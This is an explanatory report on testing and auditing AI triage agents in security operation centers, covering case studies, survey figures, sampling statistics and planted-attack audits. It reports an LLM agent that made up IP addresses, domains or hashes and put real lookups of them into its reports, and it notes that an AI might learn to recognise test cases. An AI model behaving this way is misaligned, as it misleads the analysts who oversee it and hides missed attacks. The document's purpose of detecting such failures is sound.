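*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that resembles the replay stage. The agent used GPT-OSS, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. It could search the SIEM and look up suspicious items on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' assessments of files and web addresses. The researchers ran the agent on ten real tickets from a university SOC, then investigated each ticket by hand and compared the results.

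The agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight of the ten tickets. For the other two, it produced invented or irrelevant material. It sometimes made up an IP address, domain or file hash, looked it up and put the result in its report.

This kind of error could get past a reviewer who checks only that each lookup took place. A screenshot of the lookup would be genuine, even though the address had nothing to do with the alert. Albanese and colleagues could see the error because they logged every request the agent made. A simple program could catch many such errors by checking that every address the agent looks up appears in the alert or in an earlier search result.

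With only ten tickets, the true share with such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The researchers present the test as a feasibility check and say that people would need to verify the agent's triage decisions before a SOC relied on them. They did not time the manual investigations, so their suggestion that the agent could save a lot of time is still a guess.

### Fourteen months inside a university SOC

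Several of the same researchers also worked on the Companion, the agent that Banstola and colleagues built while two of them worked shifts as analysts. Its introduction followed part of the staged approach. The two researchers first used it on their own tickets and offered it to others only once they were comfortable relying on it. The SOC's managers then chose which analysts could use it, to reduce the risk that a beginner would miss one of its mistakes. The analysts were told about its limits and could ignore it.

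The Companion stayed at the recommendation stage throughout. It had no side-by-side stage, so there are no independent verdicts to compare with its own. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring other analysts to redo some tickets.

The missing baseline also makes the time savings hard to judge. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and had estimated 15 minutes by hand. A second analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes with it and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The second analyst may have saved time on hard tickets or lost it on easy ones. The Companion's timer also kept running during interruptions, so the actual working times were probably shorter.

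#### What analysts resisted

Before the researchers added screenshots, one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand.

Analysts often rejected the Companion's advice on what to do next. On the 70 tickets with an uncertain or malicious verdict, they deleted the recommended action from 34, or about half, and filed the report with no action recommended. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts kept the recommendation on 69% of all 108 tickets, but that figure includes 38 harmless verdicts, which recommended nothing that an analyst could delete.

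The analysts usually kept the evidence above the recommendations they deleted, so the deletions don't show that they distrusted the whole report. In two cases they deleted a recommendation only because somebody had already taken the action. They never replaced a recommendation with a stronger one.

A team's choice of measure could therefore decide whether a tool passes. The Companion's text reached the final report on 91% of tickets, which looks like a clear pass, but when it gave advice, analysts followed it about 50% of the time. Neither figure measures how many attacks it missed.

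#### What analysts changed

Analysts could edit the Companion's instructions on which tools to try first, when to abandon a line of enquiry and how to lay out its report. The researchers scored how closely each final report matched the Companion's draft. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and computers. The median score was 98% when analysts used their own instructions and 70% when they used the original ones.

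Adapting the Companion may have given analysts better investigations, or just a layout they liked. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it also mixes different analysts and periods. The researchers once changed the layout themselves without changing how the Companion investigated, and the median under the revised instructions was 94%.

Editable instructions also complicate testing, because an analyst who tells the AI to abandon a search sooner has created a system the team hasn't tested. Letting analysts change the layout freely is fairly safe, but a change to how the AI investigates should go through the replay again before it affects which alerts the AI may close.

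### Tools built inside a company's SOC

A similar project in a company's SOC met different obstacles. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, which Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues presented at a workshop in February 2026, describes how two graduate students worked remotely with the security team for six months. They built AI tools to find the root cause of an incident, identify computers that had stopped reporting to the security system, and write SIEM searches.

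The search-writing tool needed examples of how analysts investigated different alerts, but much of that knowledge was unwritten. The analysts were willing to help but kept putting it off until the SOC's director made it a requirement. Once they saw how much the examples improved the tool, they asked for a way to add details from the alert they were investigating.

Work on the tool for finding silent computers slowed because the analysts involved also had jobs on another team. Early users also didn't understand how to operate the tools or what data the tools could reach. A manager planning a staged introduction should therefore set aside time for analysts to write down local knowledge, rather than expect them to do it between alerts.

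A month after Hahn and colleagues left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. This follow-up is worth copying, because analysts may use a tool partly to please the people who built it. The study didn't measure whether the tools gave correct answers, so their continued use is evidence only that analysts found them helpful.

### How much value SOCs report

Most SOCs do much less to adapt their AI. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs by SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing SOCs. About 65% used off-the-shelf AI without customising it. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% good value, while 71% reported "some value or none at all".

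The 71% combines "some" value with "none", and "some" could mean a useful amount, so it would be wrong to quote it as 71% getting marginal or no value. The article doesn't give the split, and it is a contributed piece that promotes Conifers, which sells AI for SOCs. SOC-CMM's *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes*, a discussion page on its own forum, confirms that the report exists but gives no figures. Anyone using the 71% for a budget decision would need the split from the full report.

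The article attributes the disappointing results to AI tools that don't share information, which is the problem Conifers says it solves. The quoted figures can't establish that cause because they measure only what people thought of their AI.

The measures that SOCs already use may not reveal the problem either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* quotes the SANS Institute's advice to deploy vendors' AI tools where they fill a known gap and "measure results against existing metrics". But it also reports that the number of incidents handled is the most common SOC metric for the tenth year running. An AI that closed real attacks as harmless could improve that number.

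### Why "99% of closures were correct" proves little

Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 real attacks, and the AI escalates 60 of the attacks and closes every other alert. It has missed 40% of the attacks, about the same share as the best of the five standard methods in the ALERT-BENCH study. Yet 99.6% of its closures (9,900 of 9,940) are correct.

An obvious way to look for the 40 missed attacks is to recheck a random sample of closures. If p is the share of closures that are wrong and n is the number checked, then

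chance of finding no missed attack = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.4% of closures are missed attacks, a reviewer who checks 300 closures and makes no mistakes still has about a 30% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team has to check about 745 closures, which takes 186 hours at 15 minutes each.

If reviewers see the AI's verdicts and miss 46% of the wrong ones, as analysts did in Microsoft's trial, the team needs about 1,380 checks. The number also rises when attacks are rarer, to about 75,000 checks if only one alert in 10,000 is an attack and the AI still misses 40% of attacks.

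If reviewers check 300 of the 9,940 alerts the AI closed and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. That would be about 99 wrongly closed alerts, so the AI could have missed almost every attack.

Random checks are an inefficient way to look for missed attacks, but they are useful for finding common faults, such as the AI quoting evidence that doesn't exist or closing alerts after a failed search. A fault that affects 5% of closures would almost certainly appear in a sample of 300.

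### Better ways to find missed attacks

#### Planting test attacks

A team can stage a harmless attack and see what the AI does with it. Because the team knows the attack is real, it doesn't have to search thousands of closed alerts to find a mistake. If the AI misses 40% of such attacks, six tests give a 95% chance of catching at least one miss, while random checks would take 745 to give the same chance of finding an error.

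To test the AI on a case like the clerk's, the team could create an account for a fictional payroll employee and give it a few weeks of ordinary activity. A colleague would then log in through a server in Brazil at 3 a.m. and set up mail forwarding. The usual detection rules should raise the alert. If they don't, the team has found a fault in those rules and should record it separately from the AI's results.

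Someone outside the shift must know about the test, so that they can stop the response before it disrupts anyone. The account used shouldn't be called "test", and the team should vary the attack from one test to the next. Otherwise the analysts, or an AI that keeps a record of past cases, may learn to recognise the tests.

Fifty planted attacks would give a reasonable estimate of recall. If the AI caught 30 of them, its true recall for attacks like these would probably be between 45% and 74%. Recall for real attacks may be lower, because people can plant only the kinds of attack they have thought of.

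#### Checking risky closures more heavily

Some closed alerts are more likely than others to be missed attacks. In the ALERT-BENCH study, agents were much more likely to close attack alerts when their searches had found nothing, so alerts closed after an empty search deserve extra attention. So do closed alerts that involve powerful accounts, new detection rules or a recently changed log.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,940 closures followed a search that returned no results, and that these 1,000 include 30 of the 40 missed attacks. The error rate in that group is 3%, so checking about 100 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. The team should still check some of the other closures, in case it is wrong about which ones are risky.

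The audit must also keep the results for risky closures separate from those for the rest. Suppose reviewers check 200 risky closures and find six missed attacks, then check 100 of the rest and find none. The combined error rate is 2%, which would mean 199 missed attacks across all 9,940 closures, although the alerts contained only 100 attacks in total. The right calculation applies the 3% error rate for risky closures to all 1,000 of them, which gives an estimate of 30 missed attacks. The rest need a separate estimate, which is zero so far, though 100 checks are too few to be confident in it.

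#### Tracing incidents back

When the team confirms an attack by some other route, such as a customer's complaint or a police warning, it should search its closed alerts for the same accounts, computers and addresses. If the AI closed a matching alert, the team can read the AI's searches to see where the investigation went wrong. The team therefore has to keep those searches, along with the verdict, the model version and the instructions in force at the time.

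In a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, 60% said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident (IT-Online, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, 2026). The question was about ignored alerts, not alerts closed by AI, and the vendor benefits from a high figure. But the result suggests that many organisations sometimes connect an incident to an earlier alert, even if only informally.

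Tracing back uses real attacks, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. But it can take months, and it covers only attacks that have been discovered, so a year with no known misses doesn't prove that the AI missed nothing.

#### A monthly audit for a small team

A small SOC could combine these methods each month by planting ten attacks, checking 100 risky closures and 50 others, and tracing back every confirmed incident. At 15 minutes each, the 150 checks would take about 38 hours, roughly one analyst's working week. If the AI caught all 60 attacks planted over six months, its miss rate for attacks of those kinds would probably be below 5%.

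If the audit takes a week of work each month and the AI saves less than that, the team should let the AI close fewer types of alert. If the team cut the audit instead, it couldn't tell whether the AI was saving time by missing attacks.

### What changes after launch

A system that passes every stage may not be reliable enough for the same permissions six months later. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) reports that Prophet Security and former Gartner analysts advise testing whether an AI stays reliable over time, including when attackers try to fool it and when the organisation's systems change.

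#### Model updates

A supplier may replace the model behind a product or alter its instructions, and this can change the mistakes the product makes even if its name and screens stay the same. AIDA's miss rate, for example, varied widely depending on the model it used.

The team should keep a fixed set of old cases and planted attacks, and replay it before accepting any change. The contract should require notice of updates and, ideally, let the customer stay on the old version until the replay is finished. Some suppliers may not agree to that, in which case running a few of the cases every day would reveal a sudden change but might miss a subtle one.

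The test set needs new cases from time to time, because if engineers keep adjusting the AI's instructions until it passes, the score will show how well they have fitted the AI to those cases.

#### New and missing logs

If the company moves to a new mail system, the AI may keep searching the old log and find no forwarding rules. Whenever a log changes, the team should create a harmless event, such as a forwarding rule on a test account, and check that the AI finds it.

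PCQuest reports that Bugal also recommends testing whether systems still record important events under heavy load and in abnormal conditions. For critical systems, he suggests sending logs to the SIEM in near real time instead of after a delay of, for example, 15 minutes. With such a delay, an AI that investigates within a minute of the alert could finish before the evidence arrives.

The business changes too. If the company opens an office in São Paulo, logins from Brazil become ordinary for some staff, so the evidence the AI needs to close alerts about those logins should change.

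#### Reviewers' attention

Analysts who see a long run of correct verdicts have less reason to check the next one. The Companion's users may have been unusually careful, because the SOC hadn't officially adopted it and they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say it would be interesting to see how trust changes once managers approve such a system.

A team can measure reviewers' attention by planting wrong verdicts in the review queue, much as Bono did in Microsoft's trial. If reviewers catch eight out of ten in the first quarter and four out of ten in the third, the approval step has become much weaker, even if the AI is as accurate as before. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, but a fall of that size is worth investigating. Managers should tell reviewers in advance that such tests happen, and use the results to adjust workloads and screens. If managers punish individuals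 over the results, analysts may start rejecting correct verdicts to be safe.

#### Junior analysts' skill

New analysts learn to recognise an attack partly by investigating hundreds of harmless alerts. If AI handles those alerts, beginners get less practice and see only the difficult cases. Several SANS instructors warn that an analyst who trusts AI output without the skill to question it becomes the weak point, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026).

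Most analysts at the university SOC are students who stay for one to two years. If AI had done the routine investigation for all of them, within two years hardly anyone there would have learned to do it alone. However, only experienced analysts had the Companion, and they had already learned to work without it.

Direct evidence that AI weakens analysts' skills is thin. Banstola and colleagues recorded about three months of use and did not test anyone without the Companion afterwards. Bono's trial tested each analyst only once, so it could not measure change over time. The closest evidence is Bono's finding that newer analysts caught more phishing than experienced ones, which he attributes to the newer analysts' daily practice. If he is right, analysts who stop practising may get worse.

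Some analysts report the opposite effect. One Companion user said the tool took away the boring parts and left more time to study the ticket in depth. An analyst in the company studied by Hahn and colleagues said that using the tools "helps us learn more". These are their own impressions, and people can feel they are learning while becoming more dependent on help. Near the end of the study, the same Companion user also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

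A SOC can check whether its analysts' recall without AI is falling by having them judge a set of past cases unaided before launch and every six months afterwards. If five analysts judge 16 different attacks each, the 80 decisions are just about enough to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 60%, but not a smaller one.

To preserve investigative skill, the team can give juniors a random share of ordinary alerts to investigate from the beginning, hiding the AI's report until they have written down a verdict and their reasons. A senior analyst then goes over any differences from the AI's report with them. This takes up some of the time the AI saves, but it gives the team a steady supply of independent verdicts to compare with the AI's, and people who can keep working when the AI is offline.
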